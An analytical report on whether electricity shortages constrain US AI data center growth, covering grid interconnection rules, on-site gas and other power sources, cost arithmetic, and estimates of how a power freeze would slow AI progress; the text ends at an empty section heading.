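The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) changed the rules for connecting power plants to the grid in 2023. Grid operators now study projects in groups, so one withdrawal disrupts fewer of the others. Developers must pay larger deposits and show that they are ready to build, and grid operators face penalties for late studies.

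PJM stopped reviewing new requests in 2022. In August 2026, it accepted 715 projects totaling 201.5 GW into its first group under the new approach, and it aims to finish the studies in one to two years. It also has a fast track for large plants that can open within three years, limited to ten plants a year, according to Howland's *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* (2026).

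The Trump administration has used emergency powers to keep power plants running. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open just before it was due to close, and later renewed the order. Such orders preserve supply but don't connect new customers to the grid. In July 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centers and the power lines that serve them, but states still issue many of the permits that lines and power plants need.

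In October 2025 the Energy Department told FERC to consider national rules for connecting large users. FERC responded in June 2026 by ordering the six regional grid operators it oversees to justify their existing rules or propose new ones. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, a law firm's summary, lists the main changes FERC wants:

- Studies for large users should take 60 to 90 days. In some regions they take about nine months.
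- Developers should disclose duplicate requests.
- Large users should guarantee a minimum payment toward the grid, even if their data center never opens.
- Operators should offer temporary service, which they can interrupt, while upgrades are under way.

The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, already does some of this. It charges large users a $10,000 application fee and a study deposit of at least $100,000. It can also supply them for up to seven years with whatever power the grid has available, as FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) explains.

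PJM has had more trouble. In August 2026 it proposed to let large users connect without bringing new power plants if it could cut their power first in an emergency. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). On November 16 PJM proposed to study large users and power plants together in a one-year review, Howland reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

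These changes are too recent to have shortened waits for data centers, and they may help less than their supporters hope. If a study takes nine months of a four-year wait, cutting it to three months still leaves three and a half years. Temporary service could save much more time, because a data center would not have to wait for construction to finish.

### Which delays can money shorten?

A rich company can shorten its own wait by building where the grid has spare capacity, paying for upgrades in advance, or accepting a connection that the utility can interrupt. It can also reserve transformers and turbines before choosing a site, and pay electricians enough to leave other jobs.

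Much of this only moves the delay to someone else. If one developer outbids another for a turbine, the country still has the same number of turbines that year. High prices encourage manufacturers to expand and young people to train as electricians, but both take years. Paying more therefore shortens the wait more for a single company than for the American AI industry as a whole.

Paying more does little to move a project up a first-come, first-served queue. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in small groups that get faster studies. The most valuable projects could then go first, though the auction would not speed up construction.

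Delays to new long-distance lines are the hardest to shorten by spending more, because states and landowners can hold up a line however much a developer offers. Getting more power through existing lines is quicker. Operators can raise a line's limit when wind and cold air cool it enough to carry more power safely, or install devices that steer power away from crowded routes. FERC has asked operators to consider such technologies before building more lines.

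Paying the full cost of upgrades might win over voters whose main complaint is their electricity bill, but it would be less likely to persuade people who don't want a data center nearby at all.

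## Can AI companies get power without waiting for the grid?

The best reply to the energy objection is that although the grid is slow, AI companies can pay more for faster sources of power. Electricity is only a small part of what AI costs, so a company already spending tens of billions of dollars on a data center will pay the extra. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) makes this case and concludes that power problems will add months, not years, to construction times.

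### Where 100 GW could come from

American power generation barely grew for decades. Epoch AI thinks this is because Americans didn't need more electricity, not because the country can no longer build, as many people conclude. If demand had outrun supply, prices would have risen, but after inflation they have stayed roughly level for 20 years.

Epoch assumes that AI will need 100 GW by 2030 and looks for it in three main places:

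- **Gas.** GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, two of the three largest turbine makers, plan to build more than 200 GW of turbines between them by 2030.
- **Solar.** At the 2024 pace, the country would install 200 GW of panels in five years. Epoch counts this as 40 GW of usable supply.
- **Flexible demand.** Epoch uses the Duke University estimate that the grid has room for 76 GW if data centers cut back at peak times, and for 126 GW if they give up 1% of their yearly electricity.

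These add up to far more than 100 GW, but AI companies won't get all of it. The turbines will be sold worldwide, and American customers provide only 20% to 40% of the makers' revenue. If their share of the turbines is the same, they will get 40 to 80 GW, and grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity when demand peaks. Utilities want the same turbines and solar farms for their other customers, and Epoch says the estimates for flexible demand might be too optimistic. Epoch's sum shows that 100 GW is physically possible if AI companies outbid others for much of the supply, but not how soon they could have it.

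The United States has built power plants this fast before, adding more than 200 GW between 2000 and 2005 (Horton, 2026, *AI is going to run out of power*). The expected demand failed to appear, and by 2005 the transformer maker ABB was closing factories and cutting a tenth of its transformer staff. Manufacturers remember this, which is one reason they have been slow to expand for AI.

AI companies could pay turbine makers to take the risk. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that the three largest makers expect to earn about $100 billion from 100 GW of turbines over five years. If buyers paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the makers' investment at the current rate.

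### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimates that a data center with 1 GW of servers costs about $44 billion, with $30 billion going to the servers and the rest to the building, cooling, electrical equipment, labor and land. An off-grid gas plant to run it costs about $5 billion, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The plant therefore adds about 11% to the cost of the project.

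Electricity is also a small part of the yearly cost. With cooling and other equipment, 1 GW of servers needs about 1.3 GW of power in total, or 11.4 TWh a year. The table uses an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, close to the average for American industry. Server costs are spread over three years, after which newer chips make the servers obsolete, and the cost of everything else is spread over 15.

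| | Cost to build | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Building and other equipment | $14 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Electricity | – | $0.9 billion |
| Total | $44 billion | $11.8 billion |

The servers cost 11 times as much as the electricity, close to Epoch's ten-to-one ratio for chips. If the price of power tripled, the yearly cost would rise by $1.8 billion, or 15%.

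Whether the project would still be profitable depends on its revenue. The most it could pay per unit of electricity without losing money is its revenue minus the $10.9 billion of other costs, divided by the amount of electricity it uses.

| Revenue per year | Highest bearable price per megawatt-hour | Multiple of $80 |
|---|---|---|
| $13 billion | $180 | 2.3 |
| $20 billion | $800 | 10 |
| $40 billion | $2,550 | 32 |
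| $100 billion | $7,800 | 98 |

The two lower rows reflect industry claims. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that delaying a 1 GW data center by a quarter costs about $10 billion in revenue, according to China's Xinhua news agency (刘, 2026, *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈*). Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt each year. Nvidia sells the chips and SemiAnalysis sells research on the AI boom, so both benefit from high estimates. The calculation also leaves out salaries, interest and the cost of developing the models.

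If revenue is 10% above costs, as in the top row, a tripled power price would make the project lose money. Epoch's claim that companies could afford such a price therefore depends on AI earning a good deal more than it costs.

Delay is expensive even without counting lost revenue. Servers that cost $30 billion and last three years lose $2.5 billion of their value each quarter, whether or not they run, so a $5 billion plant that gets them running six months sooner pays for itself. A company that hasn't yet bought its chips loses less by waiting.

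### Generators on site

Behind-the-meter power is electricity generated on the data center's side of the grid meter. Holbrook and colleagues compare the main sources.

| Source | Size of one unit | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 30–115 MW for jet-engine types, about 400 MW for the largest | Small ones start within minutes, and large ones can use fuel efficiently | Makers have few delivery slots left before 2030 |
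| Piston engines | 0.5–20 MW | Utilities rarely compete for them | A large site needs hundreds |
| Fuel cells | Banks of small units | They make electricity from gas without burning it, so they cause little local pollution | Nobody has run them at gigawatt scale |
| Solar with batteries | Any size | It needs no fuel or pipeline | It needs a great deal of land and storage |

The power source has to be ready when the data center is. At the sites Epoch AI tracks, developers take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Small gas turbines have typically taken 1.5 to 2 years from order to operation, while large, efficient gas plants have taken 3 to 4 years. Many companies have therefore chosen small turbines, even though some cost over 50% more.

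As turbines ran short, buyers turned to piston engines. In September 2026, OpenAI was about to open a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computing capacity and more than 500 engines. Less than a year earlier, Epoch knew of no AI data center planning more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

Solar power is harder to use at this scale. Because of nights and winters, a 1 GW data center would need 4 to 7 GW of panels. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that they would require roughly 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers, though panels that don't turn to follow the sun might need only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers. The developer Crusoe runs a small data center in Nevada on 12 megawatts of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate, a data center would be without power for 70 hours a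 year, compared with about six on the average American grid.

A site with its own generators may still use the grid:

- **Off-grid.** The data center has no grid connection, so it needs spare generators for repairs and breakdowns.
- **Grid-parallel.** The generators and the grid both supply the data center.
- **Export-only.** The generators supply the data center and sell any surplus, but the data center can't draw power from the grid.

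A grid-parallel site can operate with a small grid connection. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt data center has 1,200 megawatts of generators and may draw up to 250 megawatts from the grid. It runs normally most of the time, but if all the generators fail, it must cut its demand by 750 megawatts. Many developers start off-grid and connect later, keeping the generators as backup.

On-site power adds to national supply only if the generators are new. In May 2026 Texas approved an arrangement between a 760-megawatt data center and an existing 1,099-megawatt gas plant in Freestone County. That plant's output would otherwise go to the grid, so Texas can order the data center to cut back and the plant to return its full output within 30 minutes.

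### Why 75 GW of orders runs so little

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for behind-the-meter AI power, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter of 2026 alone. But they expect only about 3 GW of American computing capacity to run on such power by the end of the year. The count comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells the detailed data and was an early champion of on-site gas, so a booming market is good for its business. The count does exclude projects that have announced plans but ordered no equipment.

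The two figures also measure different things. The orders count what the generators can produce, and an off-grid site needs more generating capacity than its computers use. The Shackelford County engines can produce at least 2.1 GW for 1.4 GW of computing. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which will also serve OpenAI, is planned with 2.45 GW of generating capacity for 1.3 GW of computing. At those ratios, 75 GW of generators would run 40 to 50 GW of computing.

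Much of the gap exists simply because recent orders take time to deliver, but several problems can delay or stop a project.

One obstacle is finance. Developers used to secure a grid connection for a few million dollars, while building a gigawatt of off-grid power takes billions up front. Lenders want a customer with a long contract, and customers want a credible opening date. The developer can't offer that date until it has paid deposits on the equipment, and it needs the loans to pay them.

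Air permits depend on how much a plant could emit if it ran at full power all year. Most gas plants without a steam turbine face a full federal review, which can add years, if they could emit more than 250 tons of any one pollutant. A plant with good pollution controls reaches 250 tons of nitrogen oxides at about 259 megawatts, so a gigawatt plant could emit nearly four times that much. The threshold is much lower in areas with bad air, such as Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons.

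Project Jupiter's developer tried to stay under the limit by splitting its turbines into two plants. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developer promised to hold it to 248.9. State officials said they could not enforce a cap so close to the limit. After 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92%. In August, the state's Supreme Court halted the new permit proceedings.

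The fuel cells also need gas. Jupiter's pipeline was due in August 2026, but the builder had not begun laying pipe by then and moved the date to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May. Liu reports that in September Oracle warned the developer it would delay payments if the site did not open on time in 2028.

Transformers are in short supply as well as turbines. Horton, a former energy official in the British government, argues that off-grid solar and batteries can't solve the problem for gigawatt sites because large private networks also need high-voltage transformers, which have recently taken five or more years to arrive. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives a lower estimate of two to four years. The Shackelford County campus shows that a developer can equip an off-grid gigawatt site, but a late transformer can still leave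 a finished power plant idle.

Labor is also short. SemiAnalysis estimates that data center construction will be short 288,000 workers in 2027. Piston engines require electricians, who are also needed for the data center itself. Large gas plants require boilermakers, and the United States has only 10,200.

Finally, an off-grid plant has to handle AI's sudden changes in demand without the thousands of spinning generators that help absorb them on the grid. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, demand jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. These swings can wear out a turbine's shaft, so the company added 150 megawatts of batteries.

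According to 刘, Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to be 70 GW short of power by 2028. On-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear power would fill a little over half of that gap, leaving 33 GW. The forecast may overstate demand, as many have, but it suggests that on-site power won't end the shortage within two years.

Local opposition also limits what money can do. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs report in which Goldman counted 86 projects canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and tied 76 of them directly to local opposition. On-site gas may make that opposition worse, because it puts a power plant next to the data center.

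Epoch's estimate of a months-long delay seems right for a rich company that orders early and builds in a state that welcomes it. Even Jupiter's pipeline, one of the worst cases, may be only eight or nine months late. The estimate looks optimistic for the whole industry, because companies are competing for the same engines, transformers and electricians.

### Memphis and Southaven

xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened its Colossus 1 data center in 122 days by running it on gas turbines until the grid could supply it. Ostrovsky writes that the turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. In an analysis for TIME, University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines arrived. The timing doesn't prove that the turbines caused the whole increase, but they do emit the gas.

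The company put the computers for the larger Colossus 2 in Memphis, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border. In July 2025, an affiliate bought a former power plant site across the border in Southaven, so Mississippi, rather than the Tennessee county that includes Memphis, decided on the air permit.

Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months without an air permit by treating them as temporary. In March 2026 its permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court.

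The company saved time by starting the turbines before the state had finished reviewing them, and people nearby bore the risk of pollution in the meantime. Other companies may find this harder to do. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that all but small turbines must meet a federal emission standard. Large new turbines that run continuously need nitrogen oxide removal equipment from their first day of operation.

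On-site gas also adds to climate change wherever it is burned. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, estimates that carbon dioxide emissions linked to data center growth could exceed 460 million metric tons in 2030.

### Training one model at many sites

A company that can't find 10 GW in one place could look for smaller amounts in many places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a 10 GW training run. Its summary mentions a dozen sites, but the detailed design uses 23, each near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800-kilometer fiber-optic loop that reaches from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia connects the sites.

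The method is called data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of the training data. After every step, the sites combine their results and update all the copies in the same way. The next step can't begin until they finish, so a slow connection would leave the chips idle.

Epoch imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), about 36 times as many as the largest model whose training details it knew. For training to finish in 100 days, each step must take less than about five seconds. Epoch allows the sites a quarter of a second to combine their results. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the cable, and sending the data takes most of the rest. The cable must carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

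Laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches another $120 million, a small fraction of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers and the over $150 billion needed to fill them with servers. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take only five days longer.

Spreading a run across 23 sites adds points of failure and requires permits from many local governments. The grid also needs the spare gas plants when demand peaks. Rock Springs in Maryland, which has the most unused capacity, produces only 2% of what it could over a year because it runs only at those times. Its data center would then have to pause or use other power.

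Splitting the training run across several sites doesn't avoid the grid queue either. Epoch says connection requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months, and every site in its design is larger than that. The design solves the problem of finding a single site with enough power, but it would save time only if the smaller sites could connect sooner or generate their own electricity.

Some developers have proposed training AI on many people's computers, connected over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such projects are growing about twentyfold a year but are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. Home connections typically upload at about 60 megabits a second, one hundred-millionth of what the 10 GW design needs.

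### Building abroad

American companies can also build abroad, where power is easier to get. The Persian Gulf states are the most obvious choice because they have plenty of natural gas and plenty of money to invest. They also have experience with very large electricity users. One aluminum smelter in Bahrain draws 1.6 GW, more than most of the largest AI data centers.

Building abroad is less certain to save time. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that American projects move faster than those elsewhere. Foreign sites need the same scarce turbines and transformers as American ones.

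The main objection to building data centers abroad is security. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that American intelligence agencies have more resources and expertise than their foreign counterparts, and the authority to respond to cyberattacks on sites in the United States. Someone who stole a finished model from a data center abroad would get everything the developer had paid for in training it. The host government could also cut off the power, demand access or seize the site.

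These risks matter most to advocates of racing. A company that wants to serve customers in Asia may lose little by running existing models in the Gulf. But if AGI would let its owner dominate other countries, the United States would take a great risk by training it under another government's control. Companies could reduce that risk by training at home and using foreign sites for inference, which would free up American power for training.

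The 2026 war in Iran led to a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil and gas passes. In April Epoch AI judged that a long crisis there probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing, but could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Disrupted investment could affect the United States, since a project in Texas may depend on Gulf money even if its electricity comes from elsewhere.

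### Nuclear power, geothermal power and orbit

Most of the other proposals will arrive too late to supply much AI power before 2030.

| Source | When it could matter |
|---|---|
| Restarted nuclear reactors | 2027 at the earliest |
| Advanced geothermal power | Hundreds of megawatts by 2028, perhaps 40 GW by 2035 |
| New types of reactor | First units around 2030, large amounts later |
| Data centers in orbit | No firm date |

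Restarting a closed reactor is much quicker than building one. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. OraCore, a technology website, says the reactor will restart in 2027 at the earliest. But only a few closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart, and each would add roughly a gigawatt or less. Even if several restarted on time, they would supply only a few percent of the 100 GW that AI might need.

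New reactors could supply far more power in the long run. Google's first reactor from Kairos Power, a company developing a new design, is due in 2030, according to OraCore. That reactor would test the design, and developers would then have to build many more. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* also puts nuclear power's larger contribution after 2030. A reactor's low running costs are worth little to a company whose chips will be obsolete before the reactor opens.

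Advanced geothermal companies drill into hot rock to make steam. Like nuclear plants, their plants could run day and night without burning gas. Epoch AI says one pilot plant is already running and thinks the technology could plausibly add 40 GW by 2035. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* warns that both nuclear and geothermal carry serious engineering and financial risks that deregulation would do little to reduce.

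A data center in orbit would need no grid connection, have no neighbors and, in the right orbit, get almost constant sunlight. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has explored the idea, which Knowledge Problem calls speculative. Generating a gigawatt would take about 2.5 square kilometers of panels that turn 30% of sunlight into electricity. The chips would also need huge radiators, because there is no air or water to carry away their heat. If the chips became obsolete as quickly as they do on the ground, the operator would have to launch a new set every three years.

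## How much would a power shortage slow AI progress?

A power shortage would slow AI progress without stopping it, because chips and algorithms would keep getting better. On a simple calculation, if developers could get no additional power, progress would run at a little over half its recent speed. The calculation assumes that algorithms would improve as fast as before, but they might not, since researchers need compute to find and test improvements.

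### If power stopped growing

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, has then been growing 13.5-fold a year.

If developers got no more power, their compute would still grow, because they could swap old chips for new ones, and each year's chips do about 1.4 times as much work per watt as the previous year's. Effective compute would then grow by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year.

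AI ability has tended to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute doubles, so the right comparison is between the logarithms of the two growth rates:

log 4.2 ÷ log 13.5 = 0.55

A power shortage would slow progress to about 55% of its former speed, so two years' worth would take about 3.6 years. Figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) imply that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. A year's progress on the index would fall from about 17 points to 9. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

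The example rests on these assumptions:

- Without the freeze, training compute would keep growing 4.5 times a year. Estimates of its past growth run from 4 to 6.
- Chips improve by 40% a year. OpenAI's fleet has improved more slowly. Its power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power quadrupled, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which implies a gain of about a third each year. At 30%, progress would run at 52% of its old speed.
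- Developers get no new power. This is extreme, since several very large sites are under construction. If power grew by 50% a year, progress would run at 71%.
- Companies don't lengthen their training runs or give them a larger share of their chips. Doing either would soften the freeze.
- Each doubling of effective compute keeps adding about as much ability as the last. This has held over a very wide range, but may not continue.
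- Algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year.

The last is the most doubtful, because researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They usually measure how much AI has improved, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and credit the rest to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year. The lower estimates cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text.

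| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Speed with frozen power | Two years' progress takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 39% | 5.1 years |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 52% | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 55% | 3.6 years |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 58% | 3.5 years |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 69% | 2.9 years |

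The faster algorithms improve, the less a power shortage matters. AI may already be speeding up this improvement, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would grow 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold. Effective compute would then grow 12.6-fold a year with frozen power, almost as fast as in the original example. The shortage would still slow growth, because effective compute would grow about 40-fold a year if power grew normally.

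### Experiments need power too

A freeze would also limit experiments, which use far more of a developer's research and development compute than final training runs do. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs used about 10% of that compute. If compute grows more slowly, researchers must test fewer ideas or use smaller models to test them.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled the extreme case, in which algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. In this model, slower compute growth slows algorithmic progress by the same proportion, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizons METR measures also grow half as fast.

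In the frozen-power example, compute grows by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 4.5, which is 22% of its former pace on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slowed as much, two years' progress would take about nine years. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress. With their figures for that version, progress would be about a third as fast as before, so two years' progress would take about six years.

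In OpenAI's own projections, compute grows at about its usual pace until 2028 and more slowly afterward. When the main model is applied to these projections, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

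One test of the model compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms throughout. Time horizons rose with training compute in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, across a roughly 10,000-fold range. This supports the link between compute and ability, but it doesn't show whether algorithmic progress depends only on experiments.

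Later events count against that assumption. When the paper came out, time horizons were doubling about every seven months. A year later, they were doubling every 3.6 months on METR's harder tasks. Faster growth in compute doesn't seem to explain the speedup, since OpenAI's spending on compute has kept growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Better algorithms and AI's own help with research are more likely causes.

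A freeze could also hurt algorithmic progress because some algorithms work well only in very large models, which may be why the table shows faster gains at the largest scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm brings no benefit until training compute catches up with it. In that case, if compute stopped growing, AI would eventually stop improving too, even if researchers kept finding better algorithms. But developers may have found so many algorithms of this kind because they expected bigger clusters. If they expected a freeze, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need bigger clusters.

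### Can researchers replace compute?

A company short of compute could hire more researchers, or run more AI researchers, to choose its experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so if the two are good substitutes, companies should now use far more compute per researcher.

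Economists express the answer as an elasticity of substitution. Above 1, one input can largely replace the other. Near 0, more of one is useless without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu got both answers:

- When they counted research compute in the ordinary way, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers could replace compute easily.
- When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, it was about zero. Those experiments become more expensive as the largest models grow.

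The data cannot settle which is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much compute went to research. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed it was a third of the amount used for training at every company in every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two sources may draw the line between research and training differently, but a gap that large could change the result.

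Under the second answer, a power freeze would slow progress less than it seems. In that model, the number of large experiments depends on research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. During a freeze, both would grow at the same slow pace, so companies could run as many large experiments as before and algorithms would improve about as fast. But companies couldn't speed up progress by adding millions of AI researchers.

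### Would a power limit stop an intelligence explosion?

If Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion needed only better software, a country short of power could still have one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers this possibility. Its 20 or so authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They calculate that once AI reaches expert level, one leading developer's existing compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming the AI needs as much compute to run as today's models. Experiments would limit progress more than the number of researchers would.

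Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. The main argument for an explosion in AI progress rests on the returns to research effort, which measure whether a growing research workforce can outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress speeds up if the returns are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. Estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, and with no other obstacle, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

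But the limited data suggest that no such explosion can happen if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu similarly conclude that if compute and researchers can't replace each other, an explosion would require new ideas to get so much easier to find as algorithms improve that human researchers could set it off without AI's help. They consider this implausible.

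Researchers might avoid the problem by learning to use tests on tiny models to predict how an idea will work in a large one, which they can already do to some extent. AI researchers would still have to wait months for training runs to finish.

Experts disagree about how seriously compute could limit AI progress. It came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 study. Some researchers saw it as an engineering problem that more investment could solve, and others as a physical barrier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments.

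Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or staff. For that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Even using Anthropic engineers' own high estimates of how much AI helps them, they put the gain at about 9% a point. They think this gain is rising, and they list power among the possible limits on future growth in compute.

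The laws of physics leave a lot of room for further AI progress. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much each source of progress could still add to effective compute.

| Source of progress | Possible gain | Does it need more power? |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 10¹³ times | No |
| Better chips of the current kind | About 200 times | No |
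| Better chips of any ordinary kind | About 10⁶ times | No |
| More chips, powered from Earth | About 10⁵ times | Yes |

The software gain alone would equal more than 11 years of progress at the recent pace of 13.5 times a year. If chip efficiency can rise 200-fold, it could keep improving at 40% a year for about 16 years. The software figure is very rough: Davidson and colleagues give a range from 10⁹ to 10¹⁷. They also measure the gain from a hypothetical training run of 10²⁹ operations. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ instead would make it about 200 times smaller, though still very large.

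The last row describes an explosion in which AI and robots build ever more chips. AI's share of the world's electricity would have to grow to 100 times what it was at the time, and the world would have to capture 3,000 times as much energy, mostly from the sun. A power shortage would stop that kind of explosion early, but it might not stop one driven by software.

### How would companies ration power?

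OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. It split its compute that year about evenly between serving customers and research and development. If experiments took the same 90% share of research and development as in 2024, the power went roughly as follows:

- 0.95 GW to customers
- 0.85 GW to experiments
- 0.1 GW to final training runs

Final training runs use so little of a company's power that a shortage would hardly force it to cut them. By giving half its power to one run, OpenAI could have used over nine times as much for training without any new supply. That equals a little over two years of growth at 2.8-fold a year, the middle of Epoch's forecast. The company would have to give up most of its experiments or turn away many customers, so it probably wouldn't go that far.

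Customers and experiments would compete for the rest. Cutting off customers would save power immediately but lose the revenue that pays for the next chips, while cutting experiments would keep that revenue but slow the next model. AI agents that help with research also need a growing share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

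AI companies have already begun to ration use of their models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it grew 3.4-fold. Anthropic lowered its customers' usage limits at busy hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. Epoch expects the price of the largest models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Those users might not notice a loss of quality, because small models soon match the performance of the largest earlier models.

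The leading developers can also outbid everyone else. At the end of 2025, the five with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic later rented all of the Colossus 1 data center from xAI, a direct competitor. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the world's compute and their share kept growing by a third each year, they would have about 80% within five years. A shortage would therefore hit smaller AI companies and less profitable uses first, and might not slow the leaders until they had taken most of the supply.

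Replacing old chips also frees power, but not much, because the fleet has grown so fast that its oldest chips are a small share of it. An H100 does about 1.8 times as much work per watt as its predecessor, the A100. But the roughly 900,000 A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023 draw only 0.36 GW, before cooling and other equipment, while the AI chips that Epoch AI tracked worldwide by January 2026 draw more than 10 GW.

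Replacing the H100s and H200s sold through 2024 would add much more computing power. They draw about 2.5 GW, and if chips have improved by 40% a year since 2022, new ones could do almost four times as much work with that power. Replacing them all would add the equivalent of 10 million H100s, or half the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. At $30 billion per gigawatt, it would cost at least $75 billion.

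That cost also weakens the example's assumption that a company's compute would grow by 40% a year on frozen power. To grow that fast, the company would have to replace every chip every year, or already have a steady mix of old and new ones. Suppose instead that all its chips are new when the freeze begins, and that it replaces a third of them each year. Its compute would grow by only 13% in the first year and 28% in the second, before reaching 40% in the third. If algorithms still improved threefold, progress in the first year would run at 47% of its old speed instead of 55%.

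### Has growth already slowed?

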